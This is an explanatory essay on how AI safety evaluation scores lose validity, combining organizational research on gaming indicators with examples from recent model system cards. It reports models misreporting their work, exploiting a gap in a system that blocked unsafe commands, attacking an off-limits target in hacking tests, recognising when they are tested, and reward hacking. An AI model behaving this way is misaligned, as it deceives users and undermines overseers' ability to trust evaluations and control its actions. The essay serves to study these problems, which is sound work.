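# How Trusted AI Safety Metrics Lose Validity Inside Organizations

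## What a safety metric is and what it means for one to be valid

An AI safety metric is a number that represents how safely an AI model behaves. Nobody can observe in advance everything a model will do for its users, so developers put it into test situations, count how often it misbehaves, and use the count to guide their decisions. Hospitals use waiting times in a similar way, and police forces use the share of crimes solved. Researchers who study such organizations call a number like this an indicator, meaning a figure that an organization uses in place of something it cares about but cannot observe directly. After years of use, many indicators in public agencies and firms could no longer be used to tell good performance from bad. AI developers now train and release models partly on the basis of their safety scores, so it matters whether the same will happen to those scores.

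OpenAI had planned to put a model named GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had found what it considered high levels of deception. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). It fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on how it reported its work to users.

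A safety evaluation, or eval, is a set of test situations and a scoring rule used to estimate how often a model behaves badly. The Journal did not identify the two that counted against GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier the same month, describes a test of this kind called Coding Deception. (A system card is a developer's report of a model's test results at release.) The test gives a model programming tasks and tracks how often its final message is misleading, for instance because the model falsely claims that it finished an action, verified a result or has work running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol produced such messages about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

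### How a score is made

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the usual vocabulary, which comes from engineering. A task is one test, which specifies what the model is given and what counts as success. Evaluators usually have the model attempt each task several times, because its output varies between runs, and they call each attempt a trial. The transcript is the complete record of a trial. A grader then evaluates the transcript or the state in which the model left its environment. The grader can be code, which is cheap and repeatable but can reject valid answers that its author did not foresee. It can also be another model working from a rubric, which can handle free text but needs regular calibration against human judgment. Human graders are slow and expensive.

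Suppose the task is to repair a program whose test suite will not run. The model edits the code, fails to run the tests, and writes a closing message. The trial passes if the model admits in that message that the tests never ran, and fails if it claims that they all passed. If 40 of 1,000 trials fail, the score is a misreporting rate of 4%.

Every step involves choices, and some of them change the number a great deal. In another test from the Astra card, evaluators look at what the tested model does after a second model blocks one of its commands as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5% of these trials. By far the most common failure was retrying much the same command, but in 0.3% of trials the model exploited a gap in the blocking system. If the grader had counted only the exploits, the failure rate would have been 0.3% instead of 5% for the same model. The score also depends on how many times the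 model has to succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. If it has to succeed three times out of three, the figure drops to 0.75³, or about 42%.

OpenAI picked the coding-deception tasks because they tend to bring out dishonesty, and ran them without the standing instructions against deception that its products carry. It does not expect the resulting rates to match those in real use. A score therefore means rather little by itself, and is mainly useful for comparing two models given the same tasks and the same grader. OpenAI also cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from older cards directly with new ones.

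### Where the score goes

The people building a model are usually the first to see its scores. Anthropic advises teams to keep a suite of tasks that the system already handles and run it continuously, so that they can tell early from a falling pass rate that something has broken.

Other scores work as gates, which a model must pass before it can be used or released. With the Astra models, OpenAI introduced what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff may use it. Public release is a later gate, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not get past it. When a model passes, the developer reports its scores in the system card and often in advertising.

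People decide whether a model passes these gates, and they have launch dates to think about as well as scores. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the system card's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That fault is at least related to the one that helped keep GPT-6.1 from being released.

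### Validity, discrimination and audit measures

Validity is how well an indicator reflects what it is supposed to measure. A coding-deception score is valid to the extent that models with better scores mislead people less. Discrimination is how well an indicator separates better performers from worse ones.

Discrimination depends on where the scores lie. When failure rates are low, a test has much less power to detect that one model fails twice as often as another. Suppose two models each go through 500 trials, and one misreports twice as often as the other. If their true rates are 20% and 10%, the gap is 10 percentage points with a standard error (roughly, the variation to expect by chance) of about 2.2 points, so the ranking would not be in serious doubt. If the rates are 2% and 1%, the evaluators should expect ten failures against five. The gap is then 1 point with a standard error of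 almost 0.8, and the worse model would tie or come out ahead in about one run out of eight.

HealthBench is a public test of how well and how safely models answer health questions. Its Consensus version is saturated, meaning that nearly all current models score near the maximum. The five models in OpenAI's table all score between 95.1 and 95.6 out of 100 on it. On the Professional version, which covers clinicians' use of models, the same five score between 51.8 and 64.7.

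Checking validity requires evidence from outside the test. An audit measure is a second measure of the same thing that carries no reward, so nobody has a reason to push it up. If the main score rises while the audit measure stays flat, the rise is suspect. OpenAI has a rough equivalent for health. It reports that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on other, held-out internal tests much better than gains on the older versions did. For misconduct in coding, the closest equivalent in the Astra card is a replay of about 54,000 past tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with a monitor flagging bad behavior. But OpenAI also cites that result as evidence that Astra is better aligned, so this measure does carry some reward.

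### Three failures that look alike

People often say that a test "no longer works" and mean quite different things by it.

A test can be invalid from the day someone writes it. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, which the grader marked as a failure. A deception test that counts every false report of finished work also counts honest mistakes, so it partly measures competence, and a more capable model will look more honest than it is. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) says that many existing evaluation suites were limited as indicators of capability or safety. Years of use did not cause these limits, and the remedy is to write better tasks.

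A test can also become saturated, meaning that it no longer separates models, while remaining valid. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models saturate them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in twenty-nine. Ulurmak and Kurban add that saturation does not prove a benchmark invalid, but it makes a small difference in scores weaker evidence of a real difference between models. All the models may have become good at what the test measures. A saturated test can still give warning if a model's score suddenly drops.

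The remaining possibility is that a score used to follow behavior but no longer does. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a clear case from capability testing. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

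This failure is the hardest to notice because a metric can still discriminate very well between models. For one test in the Astra card, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, off-limits target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits target in 55.4% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test separates the two models unusually cleanly, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether Astra respects limits in general or has learned what this sort of test looks like.

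Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so in its written reasoning. It threatens validity because a model that can tell tests from real use may behave well only in tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days of access to a near-final version of Astra. It found that the model stated it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

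Evaluators can detect saturation from the spread of scores alone, and they can often identify a test that was bad from the start by reading its tasks carefully. They need an audit measure or observations of real use to detect a score that no longer tracks behavior, and researchers have measured such gaps in real use. An indicator is said to run down when it gradually loses discrimination or validity as an organization uses it. Research on public agencies traces running down to four processes, which range from real improvement to concealment.

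### Goodhart, Campbell and the parties that adapt

Two observations from the 1970s explain why using an indicator might damage it. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from a 1997 essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Campbell's law comes from a 1976 paper on evaluating social programs by the American social psychologist Donald Campbell. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell, whose examples included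 school test scores, went further than Goodhart by claiming that the measured activity itself gets worse.

Both laws need somebody or something that adapts. An AI safety score has three candidates.

A model can learn the test during training, because training strengthens whatever earns reward and may include the test situations or close relatives of them. Developers know this and try to keep such situations out of training. OpenAI states that it built the blocked-command test after Astra had finished training, and that it created no training environments aimed at the off-limits-target test. Its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions across other tasks. The hope is that the model will also avoid these behaviors in real work, but it might avoid them mainly in situations that resemble tests.

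The team that builds the model adapts too. Its members use the scores when they choose the data, the training methods and the version to keep, so a model can result from many rounds of selection on a test even if it was never trained on that test. Anthropic recommends evals partly because they define metrics that researchers can optimize against, and warns in the same guide that one-sided evals lead to one-sided optimization.

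Finally, the company that reports the score decides which tests to run, which results to publish and what to put next to them. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model and cites as one piece of evidence a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. This looks like the off-limits-target test, about which OpenAI wrote in the system card that a zero rate does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world settings. Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only the launch post will come away more confident than one who reads the card.

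### What research on organizations can contribute

Older findings from research on organizations should transfer fairly well to teams and companies. They have deadlines, competitors and superiors who want the number to go up, as did the hospital managers and police commanders whose indicators researchers have followed for decades. AI developers do have unusually strong tools for checking themselves. For example, they can rerun the same situation thousands of times on a frozen copy of a model, which no hospital inspector can do with a ward.

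The analogy is much weaker for the model. An official who games a target usually knows about the target and has something to gain. A model in training can learn to game one without knowledge or motive, because training reinforces whatever scored well. This can happen in weeks, while an agency takes years. Employees also nearly always know which of their numbers count, whereas a model may or may not recognize a test, and if it does, what it writes may not show it.

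Researchers could see public indicators lose validity because agencies kept the same indicators for years. AI safety tests can change much faster. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and had updated some of the card's alignment evaluations by September 22. A test that changes this quickly has little time to lose validity, which may protect it, but outsiders are also left without the long, stable series of scores they would need to see a decline.

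## Theory: four processes that wear out an indicator

The standard explanation of why indicators wear out comes from *The Performance Paradox*, a 1994 paper by the management scholars Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta. They claim that almost any measure loses variance as people use it, meaning the scores bunch together. Meyer restated the argument for business readers in *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002), and van Thiel and Leeuw adapted it to government agencies in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (2002).

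The two later versions differ over what an indicator loses. Meyer defines a firm's performance as the cash it has yet to earn. Nobody can observe that today, so every measure is a second-best guess, and Meyer worries mainly that the guesses will stop differing from one another. Van Thiel and Leeuw worry about validity, and define the performance paradox as a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model faces much the same problem as Meyer's manager, because it wants to know how the model will behave with future users. Unlike the manager, it can learn much of this within weeks of release.

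The four causes are the same in both versions: positive learning, perverse learning, selection and suppression. All four could also occur at an AI developer, but this is an analogy, since none of these authors discussed AI.

### Positive learning

Sometimes an indicator stops working because everybody has become good at the job. Meyer charts scrams, which are emergency shutdowns of a nuclear reactor, at the ten best and the ten worst plants. The count cannot go below zero, so it can fall much further at the worst plants than at the best. If the worst plants learn to run their reactors as steadily as the best, the count no longer separates the two groups, but this is nothing to regret because the plants have improved.

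A misreporting rate has the same floor. If better training lowers the rates of three developers' models from 20%, 12% and 4% to 2%, 1.5% and 1%, all three models have become much more honest, but the test can barely rank them any more. The prompt-injection tests that OpenAI dropped as saturated could be a real example of this, if the models learned to ignore hostile instructions in general and not just the kind in the tests.

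### Perverse learning

People can also learn what the indicator covers and improve only that. Van Thiel and Leeuw give the example of the British National Health Service, which had agreed that no patient should spend more than two years on the waiting list for an operation. The average recorded wait fell. But waits were counted only from the first hospital consultation, and hospitals had begun to postpone consultations, so patients waited as long as before.

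Bonuses give people a further reason to learn the rules. In *Finding performance* (2002), Meyer describes a company, under the pseudonym Global Financial Services, that paid staff in one region by a formula combining financial and non-financial measures. The staff worked out the formula and earned substantial bonuses without delivering financial results.

The closest parallel to the hospitals would be a model that learns which part of its output is graded. If a deception test graded only the final message of each task, training might teach the model to write honest final messages while still giving false progress reports as it works. The score would improve, but users would be misled earlier in the task, and as often as before.

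### Selection

Scores can converge without anyone learning anything, because organizations replace poor performers with better ones. One of Meyer's examples is the gap between the average major-league batter and the top and bottom tenth. Clubs routinely replace their weakest hitters, which helps close that gap even if no batter improves.

An AI developer saves intermediate versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can drop the bad ones in the same way. Suppose it runs a deception test of 500 trials on each of twenty checkpoints and discards any that misreport in more than 2% of them. The remaining checkpoints will all have similar scores. If the test is valid, they will also tend to be the more honest ones, so the selection is sensible. But the developer can no longer cite the 2% as independent evidence of honesty, because it discarded every checkpoint with a higher rate.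 Even if all twenty really misreport 3% of the time, about two would still pass by luck.

### Suppression

Differences in performance may persist while the organization ignores them or leaves them out of its reports. Van Thiel and Leeuw point out that an agency can report only on its most efficient parts, or omit whatever is hard to measure. They cite an analysis of annual reports that Dutch public bodies entered in a competition for the best one. Figures on inputs and outputs were common, but even in these reports, figures on productivity, quality and cost price were "notoriously absent". Some of these omissions are probably due to neglect rather than concealment, but either way, readers cannot compare the agencies on quality.

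A developer would be suppressing a difference if it ran a test at four reasoning settings, found that its new model did worse than the old one at the highest setting, and published only the average. Suppression is easier to undo than perverse learning because the true figures still exist, and an employee or an outside evaluator with enough access can find them. With perverse learning, the model has learned to satisfy the test, so even the developer's own files may contain only good scores.

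### What happens to the numbers

Meyer concedes that the causes of running down are "often indistinguishable". A small calculation shows why. Let each model's score be the sum of its true performance and some random noise. Across models, performance has a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 0.25. If everything else in the score is unrelated to performance, the correlation between the two is

√(variance of performance ÷ variance of score),

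which here is √(1 ÷ 1.25), or 0.89.

If learning or selection reduces the variance of performance to 0.1 while the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to √(0.1 ÷ 0.35), or 0.53, without any gaming. If performance instead keeps its variance of 1, and gaming unrelated to performance adds another 1 to the indicator's variance, the correlation is √(1 ÷ 2.25), or 0.67.

| Case | Variance of performance | Variance of score | Correlation | Random pairs of models ranked correctly |
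|---|---|---|---|---|
| New indicator | 1 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 85% |
| After learning or selection | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 68% |
| After independent gaming | 1 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 73% |

The last column assumes bell-shaped distributions, and a coin toss would get 50%. By this standard, real learning damages the ranking more than gaming does. But a developer also wants each score to reflect the model's true performance. After real learning, the scores are as accurate as they were at the start, with a typical error of 0.5, so a high score still means a good model. After gaming, the typical error is more than twice as large, and the scores are too high on average because gaming pushes them up.

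Gaming in this example makes the scores spread out, whereas Meyer's chapter *The running down of performance measures* assumes that differences between scores usually shrink as the scores improve, whether or not performance improves too. That assumption is fair if every model learns the same trick. If only some models learn it, a developer watching only the spread would conclude that its test distinguishes between models better than ever. If the developer then picked the top scorer, it could expect only 44% of that model's lead over the average to be real, compared with 80% when the indicator was new.

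Gaming can also produce exactly the same scores as real improvement. Suppose every model closes 68% of the distance between itself and the best one. If the improvement is real, the weakest models become good, the variance of performance falls to about 0.1, and the scores bunch up as in the second row of the table. If the models only appear to close the distance, the weakest are as bad as before, but every model gets the same score as it would with real improvement. The correlation with true performance is 0.53 in both cases. No analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases without an audit measure.

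Many safety tests consist of items that a model either passes or fails. If a share *p* of models pass an item, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of them pass and about 0.02 when 98% do. An item with a 50% pass rate separates half of all pairs of models, while one with a 98% pass rate separates about 4%. A saturated test, whose items nearly every model passes, can therefore measure the models' overall level accurately but do little to rank them.

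### The Dutch police and the clearance rate

An indicator can also make performance look worse than it is. The traditional measure of detective work in the Netherlands is the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. In 1999 Caspar Wiebrens and S. Essers examined a period in which the rate was falling. According to van Thiel and Leeuw, the police were arresting more offenders at the time, and more of them were being prosecuted and punished.

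Crime had become more violent, but the clearance rate counts a murder the same as a petty theft. The police were also arresting more groups for offenses committed together, such as vandalism, so each arrest cleared fewer crimes. Arresting five vandals for wrecking one bus shelter clears a single crime, whereas arresting one burglar may clear five. Wiebrens and Essers concluded that the indicator was at fault, not the police, and called for abolishing it.

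This case does not fit any of the four processes well. The counting rule stayed the same while the thing it counted changed. The police had not learned to game the rate, and nobody had hidden anything. Something similar could happen to an AI test if models took on longer tasks. Suppose a model makes a false report at 0.2% of the steps in a task, and a test fails any task that contains one. With ten steps per task, the failure rate is 2%. A later model makes a false report at only 0.1% of steps, but its tasks have a hundred steps, so it fails 9.5% of them and looks almost five times worse.

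It is less clear than the story suggests that the Dutch police were doing well. In December 2002, Wiebrens, who worked for the public prosecution service, proposed a replacement measure in *Celdagen zeggen meer over doelmatigheid politie* ("Cell days say more about police efficiency"). It weights each suspect by the average sentence for the offense, so a rape suspect counts for 550 days and a suspect in a serious assault for about 61. Between 1996 and 2001 the weighted total rose by 3%, while the units the ministry uses to allot police budgets rose by 17%, so output per budget unit fell by 12%. The police may have been spending more of their time on other duties, such as helping victims, but Wiebrens found hardly any national data on these. Showing that one measure understates performance requires a second measure, which is based on its own definition of performance. Wiebrens used the definition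 of the prosecution service, which depends on the police for its cases.

The worn-out clearance rate did not set off the constant search for new measures that Meyer describes, though that may happen in firms. Politie, the Dutch national police, still publishes the rate, which was 27% in 2023. It notes that the rate is lower for crimes reported online and for those without physical contact, so a shift toward such crimes would again lower the overall rate.

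### Unintended and deliberate paradoxes

Van Thiel and Leeuw call the police case an unintended paradox and the hospital case a deliberate one. They trace the unintended kind to heavy monitoring, weak reporting requirements, and goals that are vague, conflicting or hard to quantify. In the deliberate kind, an organization exploits the gap between the indicator and the goal, or misreports its results.

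Their example of job agencies shows how one can lead to the other. The state wants these agencies to help the people who most need it, such as the poor and the uneducated, but it counts how many clients find work. The agency with the best figures will be the one that takes clients who would have found work anyway, which is called cream skimming. Some Belgian welfare services skipped difficult clients in favor of easy ones. This can start unintentionally, because staff who try to do well on the count will drift toward it. Once managers see that it works, they can do it on purpose.

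Van Thiel and Leeuw conclude that a deliberate paradox is possible only where the conditions for an unintended one already exist. This seems right for most gaming, though people can lie outright about results even when the indicator is sound. Their conclusion also suggests that investigators should ask whether the number had already diverged from the goal before they ask whether anyone cheated.

By analogy, a developer may want its models to be honest about long, messy projects but test them on short, tidy tasks, because a grader can judge those reliably. The gap between this goal and the test is unintended at first, but it becomes deliberate if the team learns that its model misreports mostly on messy projects and still keeps them out of the test with a launch approaching.

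It also matters who writes the indicator. Organizations that develop their own have more room to manipulate them, according to van Thiel and Leeuw, but an overseer who writes all of them will learn only what it thought to ask. AI developers write many of their own safety tests, which makes manipulation easier. Unlike many public agencies, which are monopolies, they can be compared with competitors, but this helps only if the competitors take the same tests.

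### How well the evidence supports the theory

Much of the evidence is illustrative, which is Meyer's own word for the 1994 examples from baseball, health care, nuclear power, banking, mutual funds and ratings of new cars. The charts in the 2002 book track the spread of such figures, for instance the yields of money-market funds or the length of hospital stays. They can show that scores converged, but not that using the measures caused this, because they offer no comparison with similar measures that nobody used. They also cannot show that the measures stopped reflecting performance, if performance lies in the future, as Meyer says.

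The biologist Stephen Jay Gould offered a well-known rival explanation for the shrinking spread of batting averages in baseball. He argued that variation declines in any system as it stabilizes, even if nobody responds to the measure. Leonard (1995), in *The decline of the .400 Hitter*, noted that this can be tested, because other measures of play should then narrow too. The same doubt applies to the other examples. Hospital stays could converge because medicine changed everywhere at once, whether or not anyone was watching the average.

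Meyer also cites surveys of company accountants and controllers. The share who had been involved in changing their firm's performance measures rose from 35% in 1992 to 63% in 1996. Over the same years, the share who thought their measures served management's objectives poorly or less than adequately rose unevenly from 35% to 43%. This pattern would appear if new measures wore out quickly, but also if they were never any good.

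The theory is also hard to test because the four processes can together explain almost any convergence of scores. Evidence against it would be an indicator that organizations used heavily for years without losing spread or validity, but neither Meyer nor van Thiel and Leeuw say how many years that would have to be. Meyer writes that measures lose variance with use, "sometimes rapidly", but gives no rate. If each round of learning removes a fifth of the variance in performance, ten rounds reduce it from 1 to about 0.1. That would take a decade at an agency that reviews its results once a year, but less than a year at a developer that updates its model every month.

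A later episode in the Netherlands suggests how slowly perverse learning can start. In early 2003 the government and the police agreed that the police would send prosecutors 40,000 more suspects in 2006 than in 2002. Critics expected forces to meet the target with trivial cases. Wiebrens (2004), in *Strategisch gedrag bij politie valt mee* ("Strategic behavior by police is not so bad"), measured the weight of the first year's cases in cell days. Cases rose by 6.6%, well above the 4.7% needed to stay on schedule. Their average weight fell by 3.1%, but much of that came from Rotterdam, where a policy of restoring public order naturally brought in lighter cases. Without Rotterdam the fall was a little over 1%, within the normal yearly variation. Wiebrens thought that gaming was possible in about a quarter of the 25 forces.

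This is a better test than any of the illustrations because it compares a rewarded count with a second measure that the target did not cover. But it covers only one year, and the prosecution service that employed Wiebrens was a party to the same safety plan. The forces may have needed longer to learn, or the reward may have been too weak to make trivial cases worth the effort. Meyer's theory does not distinguish between these explanations. It holds that intense use wears a measure out faster, but it does not specify how strong a reward must be before people start to game the measure. Economists' models of incentives address that question directly.

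## Theory: why rewarding a measure changes what it measures

Economists treat gaming as a response to a reward, so they can model how it depends on the reward's strength. In the standard model, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure, and therefore pay for, only some of them. The paper's opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

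### Effort moves toward the task that pays

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still puts some effort into every task. Suppose the employer now pays an amount α for each unit of measured performance on task 1, and nothing for task 2, which it cannot measure. The worker adds effort to task 1 until one more unit costs as much trouble as it earns. The effect on *t*₂, the effort that goes into task 2, follows from their equations:

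change in *t*₂ per unit of α = −*C*₁₂ ÷ (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²)

Here *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is the rate at which work on one task makes the other more tiring. The model's assumptions keep the denominator positive, so the sign of *C*₁₂ determines whether a higher reward on the measured task raises or lowers effort on the unmeasured one. If the tasks compete for the same attention, *C*₁₂ is positive and effort on the unmeasured task falls. If doing one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and that effort rises.

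In the extreme case, every hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other. Any reward for task 1, however small, then makes the worker abandon task 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home remodeling, where the owner can check the completion date but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without such attention, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. The Dutch police reacted much less sharply to their target for suspects, and the average weight of their cases fell by only about 3%. Perhaps light and heavy cases competed only partly for officers' time, or the target did not matter much to officers.

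Some real contracts fit the model. Fast-food franchisees, who own their stores and so lose money if the stores deteriorate, keep at least 90% of sales. Managers of almost identical company-owned stores typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. This suggests that firms anticipate the problem, but it doesn't show what happens to a measure when a firm does reward it.

### A worked example

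Suppose a team at an AI developer is trying to make a model more honest in two kinds of work: short tasks, which a safety test covers, and long projects, which it does not. Call the team's effort on them *t*₁ and *t*₂, and let the trouble this costs the team be

½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 6(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

The last term is the team's pride in its work. With no reward, the team puts 4 units of effort into each kind of work. If managers then give a reward of α for each unit of the test score, which for simplicity equals *t*₁, effort on short tasks rises to 4 + 4α/3 and effort on long projects falls to 4 − 2α/3.

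Suppose users care three times as much about long projects, so that the developer's real goal is *t*₁ + 3*t*₂. Without a reward, the score is 4 and the goal's value is 16. A reward of 3 doubles the score to 8 but lowers the goal's value to 14. A reward of 6 triples the original score to 12, but the team stops working on long projects and the goal's value falls to 12.

The reward does harm only if users care more than twice as much about long projects as about short tasks, because each extra unit of effort on short tasks takes half a unit from long projects. If users cared equally about both, a reward of 6 would raise the goal from 8 to 12, and the developer would be right to use it.

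### Why an earlier correlation is no guarantee

Three hypothetical teams of this kind differ only in their pride, which is 4.5 for team A, 6 for team B and 7.5 for team C. The table gives each team's score and its contribution to the goal.

| Team | No reward | All value the reward equally (α = 3) | The least proud team values it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 / 12 | 7 / 10 | 9 / 9 |
| B | 4 / 16 | 8 / 14 | 8 / 14 |
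| C | 5 / 20 | 9 / 18 | 5 / 20 |

Before the reward, the score predicts the goal perfectly, because a team that takes pride in its work does both kinds well. If all three teams then respond equally to the reward, the score still ranks them correctly, though every team has become worse. In the last column, team A values a unit of score at 4.5, team B at 3 and team C at nothing, and the score ranks them in reverse order. The managers could not have predicted this reversal from data collected before the reward, because those data contain no information on how each team would respond.

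In *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Sloof and van Praag (2015) give the example of client satisfaction, which may be a good indicator of a salesperson's performance until the firm ties pay to it and the salesperson starts giving products away. They apply a method from *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008), which tests whether the association between a measure and the organization's goal changes once the organization introduces the measure.

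The economist George Baker worked out that managers should look at a measure's distortion instead of the correlation. A measure is distorted to the extent that people's actions affect it and the goal differently. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents this geometrically, with one arrow for what a unit of each action adds to the goal and another for what it adds to the measure. In the example above, the arrows are (1, 3) and (1, 0), which are about 72 degrees apart. At 0 degrees, paying for the measure rewards exactly the right mix of actions, while at 90 degrees it does nothing for the goal.

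A distorted measure can still correlate well with the goal, because outside events may affect both. Gibbons's example is a division's earnings and its firm's stock price, which rise and fall together with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose pay depends on them has a reason to neglect the long run. Similarly, a safety score and real behavior might improve together from one AI model to the next because both benefit from general competence. This correlation would not show that training on the score improves behavior.

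Sometimes the measure also counts actions that are worth nothing. Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, considers a worker who can raise the measure either by real work or by manipulation. Under Gibbons's simple assumptions about the burden of effort, and with a reward of 1 per unit, the worker does one unit of each. Measured performance is 2 but real performance is 1, and the burden of the worker's effort cancels out the whole gain. Halving the reward is better because this burden falls faster than output. Holmstrom sees this pattern at the bank Wells Fargo, where managers under tightening sales goals opened accounts that customers had not asked for.

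People can game a measure even when no bonus depends on it. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers may teach to the test without direct payment, because good scores suggest talent and can lead to later raises. Staff at an AI developer could game a safety score for similar reasons, or just because they want their model released.

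### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) made a broader argument of this kind about government policy. Forecasters had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting permanent inflation. Lucas objected that such relations result from people's decisions, which depend on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations, and the relation may change with them.

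Lucas's simplest example is consumer spending. Suppose people spend 90% of any income they expect to last and save every windfall. If three quarters of the variation in income is lasting, an economist will find that people spend about 68 cents of each extra dollar. If the government then hands out so many one-off payments that only a quarter of the variation is lasting, the figure drops to about 23 cents. The first estimate was correct only under the old policy. Lucas argued that, for the same reason, a record of accurate short-term forecasts is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

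OpenAI's finding that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its held-out health tests is an estimate of this sort. It describes models trained under past incentives, so it cannot show whether the relation would hold if OpenAI began to train much harder toward HealthBench Professional. Lucas's argument shows only that such a relation may break, and econometricians have disputed how often changes in expectations explain failed forecasts.

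### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In all of these models, somebody responds to the measure, but a measure can also fail when nobody does. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure.

The regressional form comes from noise. Choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. In the earlier calculation, such errors made up a fifth of the top scorer's lead even when the indicator was new. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, but it is often mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it stays weak if the errors are bell-shaped. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, higher scores among the top scorers go with worse results.

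The extremal form occurs when selection leads to cases outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer match the damage. If a model's misreporting rate on a deception test falls from 20% to 5%, the model might have become more honest, but it could reach 0% by not reporting on its work at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sudden.

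In the causal form, the person using the measure breaks its link to the goal by intervening. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an automatic grader may learn to score length. Pushing up that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

Only the adversarial form requires another agent with its own goals. That agent may act unprompted, knowing how the measure will guide decisions, or it may be motivated by the reward itself. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also fits this case. The regressional and extremal forms require only selection, such as a developer's choice among checkpoints.

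*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the adversarial form aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for it. That reason is much less convincing now that GPT-6 Astra often recognizes tests, although recognizing a test is not the same as manipulating it. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against inferring the form from the symptom alone. A score that rises while behavior stays the same could come from any of the four forms, and a developer needs evidence of the mechanism before choosing a remedy.

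### What carries over to a trained model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI. They do not claim that a model wants anything, only that it behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of qualities such as accuracy, brevity and pleasantness. The weights are

- for a quality that the evaluation covers: λ × (its weight in the evaluation) + (1 − λ) × (its true weight)
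- for any other quality: (1 − λ) × (its true weight)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behavior instead of the developer's actual goal. At λ = 0.5, a quality outside the evaluation gets half its proper weight. Wang and Huang prove that the model will then put too little into such qualities, and suggest estimating λ by comparing its behavior with and without evaluation.

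Much of this applies to training AI models. Tests cover only some qualities of a model's work, and the weight of a score in training can be treated as the wage. One difference is that employers have to compensate workers for the risk of fluctuating pay, which limits how strongly they reward a measure. Developers don't have to compensate a model for that risk, so this limit is absent in training.

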